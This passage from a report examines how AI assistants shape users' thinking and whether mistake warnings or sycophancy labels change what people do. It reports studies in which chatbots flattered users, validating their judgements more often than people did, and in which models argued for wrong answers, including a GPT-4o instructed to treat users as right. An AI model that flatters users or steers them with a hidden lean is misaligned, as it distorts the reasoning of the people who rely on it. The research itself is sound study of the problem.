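Gutoreva and colleagues draw on an older philosophical idea that a person's mind can include things outside the body. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, began with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while selecting and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that a process in the world is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened in the head. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

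Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

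Four features of the notebook support this. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed that information in the past. Clark and Chalmers thought the last feature might not be necessary. They doubted that the internet would usually qualify, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on it, skilled with it and trusting of it.

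An assistant meets some of these conditions better than others. It is easy to reach, and some people now consult it about nearly everything. But when Ruth receives a newly composed answer about Bristol, she has not previously endorsed its contents. Automatic endorsement is an even odder condition to apply, because it is the habit that leads to over-reliance. By this criterion, an assistant is more a part of the mind of someone who accepts every answer than of someone who checks each one carefully.

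The Tetris case fits assistants better than the notebook does. A student who tries out an argument, reads the assistant's objection and revises the argument is using an external process to think, wherever we locate her beliefs. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category for such cases, between what a person intends and creates from within and what outside processes contribute. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts. If so, relying on an assistant is not unnatural, and the question is whether a particular form of reliance is good for the person.

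Many philosophers reject the extended mind thesis. One common complaint is "cognitive bloat", the worry that the thesis sets so loose a criterion that almost anything a person uses would become part of their mind. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reports one proposed remedy, which counts a device only if it and the person continuously influence each other during the task. A camera used for one picture would not count, but an assistant might during a long conversation, since it and the user respond to each other.

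Regulators do not need to settle whether an assistant is part of its user's mind, just as a road sign can send a driver the wrong way without being part of the driver's mind. The five-step argument requires only that an assistant's design affects how people reason, a causal claim that experiments can test.

### A thousand analysts and one assistant

The third premise requires more than a large number of users, because influences on many people can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 analysts independently make a judgement call between two defensible options, A and B, and each is equally likely to choose either. About 500 will choose A. The standard deviation, which measures how much that count typically varies by chance, is the square root of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 16. In 95% of such groups, roughly 469 to 531 analysts would choose A.

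Suppose all 1,000 analysts use the same assistant, which leans towards A in every conversation. If 86% follow it, as in the cooperative trial, the expected number choosing A is 860. Independent analysts would almost never produce such a result by chance.

The calculation assumes that everyone uses this one assistant, that it favors the same side each time, and that a rate measured with 50 people and an agent told to argue its side applies to ordinary use. Relaxing the assumptions one at a time shows roughly how much each matters.

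| Situation | Expected number choosing A |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 500 |
| Everyone uses an assistant that always leans to A; 86% follow | 860 |
| The same, but it leans to B in 9% of conversations | 795 |
| The same as the second row, but only half the analysts use it | 680 |
| Everyone uses an assistant that always leans to A; 55% follow | 550 |
| Half use an assistant that leans to A, half one that leans to B; 86% follow | 500 |

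Even the weak lean in the fifth row matters at this scale. If the analysts chose independently, 550 or more of them would choose A less than once in a thousand tries. Yet no single analyst could tell that she had been influenced.

The last row describes the trial, where the coin flips let the agents influence individuals strongly without pushing the whole group towards one option. Assistants make people's choices uniform only if they influence people and favour the same option, so competition between assistants prevents uniformity only if the competitors favour different ones.

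A shared lean also makes second opinions less useful. Suppose a client hires three analysts and treats agreement among them as evidence that the answer is sound. If the analysts are independent and the question is evenly balanced, all three will agree 25% of the time. If they all use the assistant that leans to A, and each follows its lean 86% of the time, they will agree about 64% of the time. The client would often mistake the effect of the assistant's lean for independent confirmation.

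The same arithmetic applies to errors. Comparing answers tends to expose mistakes when people make different ones, but people who got the same wrong date from the same assistant will confirm it to each other. When the assistant is right, a shared answer is a benefit, and 860 correct answers are better than 500.

It is much less clear how uniform real users are becoming. Anthropic has warned that as AI takes over more research, its "distinctive analytical choices could stamp our collective understanding" of the economy and society. In the cooperative trial, an agent working alone nearly always made the same choices. Outside data analysis, Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited by Gutoreva and colleagues, found that generative AI made individuals more creative but their collective output less diverse.

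Models from different companies can also share a bias. CFG cites a comparison in which leading models endorsed users' judgements and affirmed their emotions around 45% more often than people did in similar situations. Someone who switched from one of these assistants to another might get a second flattering answer.

CFG also warns that assistants personalise their answers and generate them partly by chance, so two people may get meaningfully different replies to the same factual question. That would fragment opinion instead of making it uniform. Both effects could occur, on different questions. A sycophantic assistant should preserve disagreement among people who already have a view, since it tells each of them that they are right. Its own bias should show most among people who have no view yet, as was probably true of many analysts in the cooperative trial. This is a reasonable guess based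 on separate findings, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

Uniform choices can have advantages even when no option is correct. Reports that use the same measure are easier to compare, which is one reason professions adopt standards. But professions usually debate and publish their standards, and can revise them. A standard that arises because most analysts use the same AI model may have no author or adoption date.

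### Books, search engines and teachers

One natural objection is that assistants' influence on thinking is not new. Textbooks reach millions of pupils, teachers decide which questions deserve attention, and search engines have ranked information for decades. A free society mostly does not interfere with them. If influence on thinking justified regulation, a government could use the same reasoning to supervise newspapers.

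CFG's test already allows for much of this, since it rules out only influence that people cannot notice, weigh and contest. Defenders of the argument therefore need to show that an assistant's influence is harder to notice, weigh and contest than that of books or teachers, and for some comparisons they can. A biased textbook may reach every student in a country, but a critic can buy a copy, quote the biased passage and show that everyone received it. An assistant writes each reply privately for one person, so a critic can collect her own replies but cannot easily find out what others were told. Anthropic acknowledges that data on real conversations is concentrated in a handful of labs, and that outsiders must rely on analyses the labs choose to publish or on public datasets that may not reflect normal use.

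Pupils get to know their teacher over a year, and they have other teachers. A search engine ranks and omits sources, but Gutoreva and colleagues argue that its list still leaves people some comparing to do, which an assistant's single answer removes. Ru thinks the range of tasks is what is new. Earlier tools also affected thought, but one general system can now restate the problem, propose the options, supply the criteria and check the result.

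These are differences of degree, and they are shrinking as search engines add AI answers and assistants add links. Shafiabady also counts search engines and ranking algorithms as cognitive infrastructure. A critic will say this shows the category is too broad, but it is equally fair to respond that some search engines should have faced such duties years ago.

The objection is a strong argument against any rule that treats influence itself as a harm, but a weak one against rules that would let outsiders study an assistant as easily as they can read a textbook.

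### Can a regulator use so vague a term?

A company must know whether a rule applies to it and what would count as a breach, and the literature is unhelpful on both points. "Cognitive interface" as defined above could cover a spreadsheet, a newspaper or a horoscope. The related terms differ in scope. Pramod writes mainly about language models, Shafiabady includes search, and CFG studies social media feeds alongside chatbots.

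Ru's distinction between carrying out a step and steering helps somewhat. A pocket calculator carries out operations but never proposes what to calculate, while an assistant may do both. But almost any software suggests a next step, and Ru, who calls steering "cognitive governance", presents it as a working concept rather than an established measure. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a person's decisions and the AI's track each other over repeated use, or how far the person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. Neither measure would separate good influence from bad, since a patient who always follows sound medical advice would score as heavily dependent.

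Lawmakers could avoid much of the difficulty by using the cognitive interface argument to justify a rule but keeping the term out of the statute. The statute could instead cover conversational systems that the public can use for almost any task and that have more than a set number of users. Regulators can count users, even if imperfectly, and would not have to decide when a tool becomes part of someone's thinking.

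Defining a breach is harder. The coin-flip method can measure influence, but a result from one task may be a poor guide to influence in another. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that influence varies with the user, the length of the interaction and the setting, so tests of a model's replies alone will not capture it. Trials with people are slow, and companies may replace a model before the results arrive. There is also no obvious limit on how much influence is acceptable. If the analyst had no view and wanted advice, a large shift may be appropriate, and a small one might mean that the advice was useless.

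Vagueness is therefore a good argument against a ban on "undue cognitive influence" and a weaker one against a duty to measure and report.

### Interfering with someone's thinking

The extended mind thesis can also count against regulation. If an assistant is part of how a person thinks, a rule that changes the assistant interferes with the person. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. Tesink and colleagues, who explore the thesis without endorsing it, give the example of someone tearing the museum's address out of Otto's notebook. If the notebook is part of his mind, this could violate his right to mental integrity just as tampering with Inga's brain would violate hers.

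They also describe the real case of a woman with epilepsy who received a brain implant that warned her of seizures. She came to feel that it was inseparable from her own capacity to act. Years later the manufacturer, short of money, made her have it removed, and she suffered lasting distress. If the extended mind thesis is right, the removal itself may have violated her rights, whether or not it distressed her.

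*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) applies similar reasoning to chatbots. It challenges the widespread assumption that people who have long or personal conversations with an AI are confused about what it is. It argues that companies, regulators and clinicians act on this assumption when they interrupt or discourage such conversations, without first showing that the users are mistaken. Some neurodivergent people report that talking to an AI suits how they think, partly because they don't have to interpret facial expressions or hide their own habits. A limit on long conversations could remove one of their better settings for thinking.

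Bye and Kuhlmann argue that disrupting a user's reasoning requires a justification proportionate to what the user loses, even if the assistant only supports that reasoning and isn't literally part of the user's mind. They accept that companies can exploit attachment and that children and people in crisis need protection. They ask institutions to weigh the risk of suppressing a valuable use as well as the risk of permitting a harmful one, whereas current practice mostly considers the latter.

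That demand is fair, and it applies to rules about influence as well as to rules about attachment, which are the paper's concern. A compulsory pause before each answer might protect a hasty user while breaking a careful user's concentration. Nobody should assume that such a rule has no drawbacks just because it is meant to protect thinking.

But the objection doesn't favour leaving companies alone, because they interfere too. OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, according to Bye and Kuhlmann, who criticise how others dismissed those users' protests. Otto wrote his own notebook, whereas a company writes the assistant and can change its slant overnight without asking anyone. If the assistant deserves protection as part of a person's thinking, it should arguably be protected first from the company that controls it from day to day.

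How much evidence a rule needs also depends on what it takes away from users. Telling Otto that someone has altered his notebook takes nothing away from him. Similarly, users lose nothing from a requirement to disclose that an update has changed how an assistant advises people, or to let researchers test the assistant. Rules that shorten conversations, forbid recommendations or force the assistant to withhold an answer do take something away, so they need evidence of harm in proportion to what users lose.

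### Duties that follow from the label

The best-supported duty is to measure which options large assistants favour on judgement calls. A company or an outside tester could do this cheaply, without human participants, by asking an assistant the same open question several hundred times, varying irrelevant details, and publishing how often it favours each option. For the most consequential subjects, trials with people could then estimate how many adopt the option the assistant favours. CFG recommends safety evaluations of AI's effects on cognition and behaviour, a broader version of the same idea.

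Because users can see only their own conversations, the argument also supports giving independent researchers access to usage data, with privacy protections, and requiring companies to report updates that substantially change an assistant's leans. All these duties should apply to the companies that run the largest assistants, since a product with 2,000 users raises little concern about shared leans.

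Liability for false statements can be justified without calling assistants cognitive interfaces, because false statements can do harm whether or not anyone reasons through the system that made them. So can a ban on hidden paid influence, because such influence deceives people. A duty of loyalty like a lawyer's, which Radsch would like to see, requires a further argument about trust and conflicts of interest. Even a perfectly loyal assistant could still lean towards one option, such as moving to Bristol, when helping someone decide.

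Calling assistants cognitive interfaces also does not justify requiring them to be neutral. It is unclear who would define neutrality, and an official answer given to everyone would have the same uniformity that the argument warns about. A regulator could reasonably require a company to publish its assistant's lean without prescribing a different one. The long use of short warnings in assistants offers some evidence on whether reading about the lean would change Ruth's decision.

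## Do warnings that an assistant may make mistakes change what users do?

Large AI assistants already show every user a warning. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the ChatGPT notice worded "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Claude and Gemini have carried similar notices. They usually appear in small type near the text box, and they look the same whether the user asks about a recipe or a lump under the skin.

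A standard warning like this has two parts, a fact about the product and an instruction. Neither concerns a lean, so the notice can help with errors at best, and a warning about leans would need different words. Researchers have tried both. (What the notice does for the company in court is a separate matter.)

### Four steps from a warning to a decision

A warning works only if the user then doubts the answer, tries to check it, finds the error, and changes the decision. These four steps follow from distinctions in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, in which Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments where people used conversational AI to get something done. They separate skepticism, which means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, from verification and from reliance on the answer. They also separate attempting a check from succeeding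 at it, and they complain that researchers often fail to make these distinctions.

Suppose that 100 people in Ruth's position read that their share options become theirs after one year, when their contracts set four. Suppose that 40 of them doubt it, half of those open the contract, 60% of those find the clause and understand it, and 90% of those let it affect their decision. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any others:

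0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108

So about 11 people in 100 avoid the error. A warning that raised the probability of doubt from 0.4 to 0.6, which would be a very large effect for a line of small print, would increase that share to 16.2%, and about 84 people in 100 would still act on the wrong date. Even if everyone doubted the answer, only 27% would avoid the error, because the rest would fail at a later step. Making the contract easier to read, so that 90% of checks succeed instead of 60%, would help exactly as much as raising doubt to 0.6.

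The calculation probably overstates the warning's benefit. It assumes that people who doubt an answer because of a banner are as likely to open the contract as people who doubt it because something looked odd. It also leaves out that people can reject an answer they doubt without checking it. Doing so avoids some errors but also discards some correct answers.

Most experiments measure whether people rely on AI output, but not whether they become more skeptical of it or check it. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When a warning fails, it is therefore usually impossible to tell which step failed. One exception, cited in the review, is a study by Spearing and colleagues. A message discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general, but it did not reduce the effect of particular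 pieces of AI-generated misinformation on them. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed.

### Trials of general warnings

Kıyak and colleagues ran the most direct test of ChatGPT's notice. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, a reply attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other diagnosis, and the student could switch. Some students, chosen at random, saw the notice displayed prominently and the others did not. Those with the notice switched 15.9% of the time and those without it 15.3%.

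The paper's title claims more than this result supports. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have cut switching to roughly 8% or raised it to roughly 32%. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people in earlier experiments gave to advice on average, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that its credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it further. The researchers had written each case to fit both diagnoses, so switching was not necessarily a mistake, and the trial could measure ChatGPT's influence but not over-reliance on it. The one faint sign of an effect was that, among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those without it (p = 0.059).

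The trial also has a limitation common to nearly all trials of this kind. The students in the group without a warning had very probably seen the same notice many times on ChatGPT itself, so the trial compared one more reminder with none. It could not measure what users learn from the notice the first time they read it, because both groups had probably already read it.

Other experiments measured what people thought of a text rather than what they did with it. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three of them, on scientific information written by AI. Across the three, the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text. In the third, however, a statement of AI's strengths and a statement of its limitations each raised the text's credibility, while a basic disclaimer did no better than none.

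Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, suggests that admitting limitations can make a text more believable because some people take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. He calls this a transparency paradox. The idea is plausible, but his evidence is thin. Fifty-two people each rated about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI, with either no disclaimer or one that was small, bold or placed at the top. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Those who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for those who saw one, so the question can hardly have measured influence. His evidence for the paradox comes from open comments, such as one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits.

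People who notice a warning can still dismiss it. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, an older experiment with spoken disclaimers, one participant said the disclaimer stated the obvious, another thought it was there for legal protection, and a third found it only gave her more to take in.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 invented exchanges between a patient and a chatbot. Disclaimers were associated with greater willingness to seek a second opinion in some exchanges but not in others. The exchanges also differed in wording, accuracy and tone, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the survey cannot isolate the disclaimers' effect. When the chatbot's advice was inaccurate, 42% to 77% of participants disagreed that it was accurate, depending on the exchange, and 11% to 36% agreed.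 People can often doubt bad advice without much help, at least when a survey asks them whether it is accurate. A parent asking a chatbot about a feverish child would not have that prompt.

### Labels that describe a lean

A label can also describe an assistant's particular bias, which is closer to what Ruth would need. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such labels with 2,610 people who had been in a personal dispute. Each discussed the dispute with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The plainest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A second added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third also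 mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain reminder had no detectable effect, even on what people thought of the chatbot. The two sycophancy labels made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. But the labels did not reliably change what people thought about their own dispute. A protective label would make people less sure that they were in the right (a negative number in the first column below) and more willing to repair the conflict (a positive number in the second).

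| Label | Belief in being right (95% interval) | Willingness to repair (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI reminder | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
| Sycophancy label | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Sycophancy label with harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect that mattered, and that they would call a label ineffective only if the interval excluded an improvement of that size. Several intervals do not exclude it. The sycophancy labels could have reduced belief in being right by as much as 0.19 or 0.20, and the shorter one could have raised willingness to repair by 0.17. All three estimates for belief in being right are also in the helpful direction. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one, which would still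 be worth having from a line of text that is so easy to add. The experiment also had no non-sycophantic chatbot for comparison, so it cannot show what share of the flattery's effect a label might remove.

The people who rated the chatbot lower still believed roughly what it had encouraged them to believe. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, validated and cared for, and the labels did not change those feelings. They cite earlier research in which flattery worked even on people who recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that a user may accept that the assistant flatters people in general but doubt that it is flattering her. Marvel and Ju, whom they cite, similarly found that warnings did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

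If companies had to publish which options their assistants favour, researchers and regulators could use the information, but on this evidence Ruth probably could not. If she were told that her assistant tended to encourage risky moves, she might trust it a little less and still feel just as sure about Bristol. The labels' effect on people's willingness to come back could matter more over time, because someone who consults a flattering assistant less often is flattered less often, but nobody in the experiment had the opportunity to stay away.

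### A disclaimer that helped

One careful experiment did find that a disclaimer improved people's use of advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question first alone, then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose whether each piece of advice was good or bad. About a quarter of the participants saw the advice followed by a sentence beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another quarter saw the advice unaltered, and the rest saw it with one of two more elaborate changes.

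When advice on the LSAT questions contradicted a person's first answer, people without the disclaimer followed right advice 66% of the time and wrong advice 56% of the time. People with the disclaimer followed right advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 44% of the time. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 1.17 without the disclaimer and 1.62 with it (p = 0.04). The disclaimer seems to have improved appropriate reliance, and it did so better than the two more elaborate changes. If it had merely spread distrust, people would have followed right advice less often too. People with the disclaimer were also the only group to gain less confidence from wrong advice than from right advice.

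In the jar task, the disclaimer made people move less towards the advice but did not significantly improve their ability to tell good advice from bad.

Two features of the experiment might explain why its warning worked when others failed. Everyone had to answer alone first, so people who began to doubt the advice could return to their own answer. Bo and colleagues point out that this requirement is itself a way of making people think. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the medical students also answered first and the warning had no measurable effect on them. Perhaps the more important difference is that people could check the LSAT questions on the spot, since each had exactly one correct option and rereading the passage might reveal it. The medical cases fitted both diagnoses, and the beans couldn't all be counted because some were hidden behind others. If this explanation is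 right, a reminder to verify helps people who have what they need to check the answer in front of them.

The disclaimer was also new to participants, who saw it four times in about ten minutes, while a regular ChatGPT user sees the standard notice thousands of times. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore alarms that keep sounding for no reason. The disclaimer appeared at the end of each piece of advice, where readers were likely to see it, and asked them to adapt the advice to their own problem. Half the advice was wrong, so doubting it helped far more often than it would with a good assistant.

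The result may also be partly luck. Bo and colleagues tested three changes to the advice on four measures, and of the twelve comparisons with the unaltered advice, only this one was significant. If none of the changes had any effect, one such result in twelve would not be surprising. Each group had about 100 people answering two LSAT questions, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. However, Bo and colleagues cite an earlier classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Together, the evidence suggests that a disclaimer can help an engaged person with a problem they can check, at least for a short time, but few people read a standard warning under those conditions.

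### The disclaimers in medical answers

Warnings may do more good inside an answer than beneath it, but models have largely stopped including them in answers to medical questions. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), the share of these answers stating that the model was not a doctor or could not make a diagnosis fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the share was also lower for its successors, GPT-4 (16.5%) and GPT-4 Turbo (14.7%).

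Other studies still find disclaimers in many answers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports them in 82.8% of 250 text answers about low back pain, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the questions included medical images, the share fell to 28% of 50 answers, and those two models gave none. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. The studies used different models and questions, and may have counted disclaimers differently. Together, the counts support a decline on one broad set of medical questions, but they don't establish a general rate, and they all concern models from 2025 or earlier.

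In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may drop disclaimers to win trust as they compete for users, because people will worry less about false medical advice and use the product more. A more charitable explanation, which could also be true, is that models improved and users disliked reading the same sentence every time.

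Which answers carry disclaimers may matter more than how many do. A disclaimer on every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to doubt, but disclaimers on only the dangerous answers could help a great deal. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined this with ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, how often a case produced a potentially harmful answer had almost no correlation with how often it produced a disclaimer, so a patient who relied on the disclaimers to identify dangerous answers would have done little better than by guessing.

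### What people do when they check

The second half of the standard warning is an instruction to check. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed whether people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each and showed the chatbot's answer beside every question. For each person, three of the chatbot's answers, chosen at random, were right and the other three were wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web, and could also use any other source. They installed a browser extension that recorded the pages they opened, so the study did not rely on self-reports.

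Most participants opened ordinary websites, not counting other AI tools, for either all six questions (82 people) or none (63). People with more trust in chatbots were much less likely to open them. Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong had no detectable effect on whether participants looked. So they mostly checked or didn't check out of habit, not in response to errors.

Visiting ordinary websites did not predict a correct answer. One question, which asked in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, shows how a careful check can fail. The researchers treated 2009, for France, as correct and had the chatbot wrongly answer 2000, the year Estonia established a legal basis for access without calling it a basic human right. Many websites give 2000. Someone who read the chatbot's answer, searched and found a page that agreed would have stopped there, more confident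 but still wrong. Yazan and colleagues think this happened often, because participants had seen the chatbot's answer first and treated agreement between sources as the test of truth.

People who consulted other AI tools more answered more questions correctly. But individuals did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual, so people who use several tools may just be more accurate anyway. People familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were also more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, though they did no more checking than others. Knowing how these systems fail may help people more at the third step of the chain than at the second.

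These results may understate how often people check answers in other settings. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and checking a date in a contract is easier than settling a point of legal history. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who remained may not be typical. But they also knew the researchers could see which pages they opened, which if anything should have made them more likely to check.

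Records of ordinary conversations show a similar unevenness. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used an AI model to classify 368,644 replies that people sent after an assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of the replies, the user visibly questioned the answer, either by asking for support or by disputing it. But the questioning was concentrated. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned the assistant in at least 70% of those exchanges.

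The 28.7% figure could overestimate or underestimate how often users check answers. A user who silently opened another website to check would count as having accepted the answer, while one who asked "Are you sure?" would count as having questioned it, even though she had only asked the same assistant again. The conversations also came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to be recorded.

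Biswas and Lin also looked at the wording of the answers. When an answer suggested checking the evidence or seeking confirmation, users' odds of asking for support rather than simply accepting the answer were a little under a quarter higher, and so were their odds of disputing it. Disclaimers inside answers were also associated with both reactions. Warnings in the right place might prompt scrutiny, but assistants might equally add them to shakier answers, which people would have questioned anyway. Because the wording was not randomly assigned, the records don't show which explanation is right.

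### When checking is worth the trouble

People who don't check are not necessarily careless. Checking takes time, and most answers from a good assistant are right. A simple rule captures the trade-off. Checking pays when

error rate × chance that a check would detect the error × loss from acting on the error > cost of checking

Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong, a check would detect 60% of errors, acting on an error costs $100, and a check costs $2. The expected gain from checking is 0.02 × 0.6 × $100 = $1.20, which is less than $2, so a sensible user doesn't check. If 10% of answers are wrong, the expected gain is $6, and she should check. The break-even error rate is about 3.3%.

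The rule also shows that general doubt can do more harm than good. In the invented chain, suppose that a warning raises doubt from 0.4 to 0.6 for every answer, right or wrong. With an error rate of 2%, 1,000 answers contain 20 errors, and the warning would lead to 100 more checks and save about one more person from an error. At these prices, the extra checks would cost 200 and save 108, leaving users slightly worse off.

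This is why better models weaken the habit of checking. The table keeps the other numbers fixed and lets the error rate fall.

| Error rate | Gain from a check costing 2 | Is it worth checking? | Undetected errors per 100 answers | Average cost per answer, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| 5% | 3.0 | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| 3% | 1.8 | No | 3 | 3 |
| 2% | 1.2 | No | 2 | 2 |

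When the assistant's error rate falls from 5% to 3%, the user stops checking its answers, so the number of errors that get through rises from 2 per 100 answers to 3. She is still better off overall because she saves the time she spent checking. A decline in checking is therefore not by itself evidence of a problem. It becomes a problem when, for example, a doctor or accountant saves time by not checking, but her patient or client bears the loss from the extra errors.

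Actual users don't know the error rate, and the standard warning doesn't give it. "Can make mistakes" is equally true of a model that is wrong once in ten answers and one that is wrong once in a thousand. Published test scores can also mislead users. Blanchard and colleagues cite a trial by Bean and colleagues in which three models, given medical cases directly, identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. Members of the public who used the same models identified them less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people relying on their usual resources. A user who heard the first figure might assume an error rate of about 5%, but people using the models failed to identify relevant conditions more than 65% of the time.

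People probably estimate the error rate from the mistakes they notice. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that this explains earlier findings better than a stable attitude of trust does, and that recent, visible errors strongly affect reliance. Someone who asks five factual questions a day will get a wrong answer about every two days if the error rate is 10%, and about every ten days if it is 2%. She will notice few of these errors unless she checks. As she checks less, she notices fewer mistakes, and the assistant comes to seem more accurate than it is.

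Whether users check a reply should depend on the stakes as well as the error rate, so the standard warning gives decent advice when it tells them to check *important* information. If a mistake about the share options would cost Ruth £3,000, then even with an error rate of 2% the expected gain from checking is £36, which is worth a quarter of an hour with the contract. However, the important information in a reply is not marked. The date on which the options become hers may take up half a line in a paragraph about tax, and the warning can help Ruth only if she already knows that the date matters.

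### Advice with nothing to check

The rule fails for judgement calls. Once Ruth has confirmed the salary, the rents and the date in the contract, no false statements remain. The error rate for what is left is zero, so she can expect to gain nothing from checking it, however much depends on the decision. Similarly, the analysts in the farming cooperative trial could have rerun every calculation without learning which measure of productivity to prefer.

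People can learn to discount a human adviser who keeps giving bad advice, even if they cannot check any single piece of it. If they could learn to discount an assistant's bad advice in the same way, they might not need a warning. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that this depends on people learning how each decision turned out. Participants answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the early conversations, the model argued for the right answer with some participants and the wrong answer with others.

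When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned how much to trust the model. They went along with the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, with no reliable difference between the two. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building gradually as the model gave correct answers. Students who tried these hard questions alone got about half right, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the model's arguments against.

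Ruth will never get that kind of feedback. If she moves to Bristol and is unhappy, she won't know whether she would have been happier in Leeds, or whether to blame bad advice or bad luck. If she is happy, she will probably credit the assistant, although she might have been even happier if she had stayed. She could ask it about every large decision for ten years and still have no reliable way to tell which way its advice is biased.

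## What do courts and regulators count as an adequate warning?

The experiments judged warnings by whether people went on to make better decisions. Courts and regulators usually ask whether the company told users that answers can be wrong, or whether having told them protects the company when somebody sues. Whether the warning prevents harm is a test in only some branches of law. A line of small print can pass the first two tests and fail the third, so it matters which test an official means when calling a warning adequate.

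### Three cases in Italy

On 30 April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed three investigations into how AI companies warn Italian users about hallucinations. The companies were DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France and Scaleup, a Turkish firm whose app Nova AI gives access to other companies' chatbots. The Authority did not find that any of them had broken the law. Italian law lets it close a case without such a finding if a company offers commitments to fix the problem, which then become binding. The Authority accepted DeepSeek's commitments on 16 December 2025, Mistral's on 17 February 2026 and Scaleup's on 21 April 2026. A company that doesn't comply faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million.

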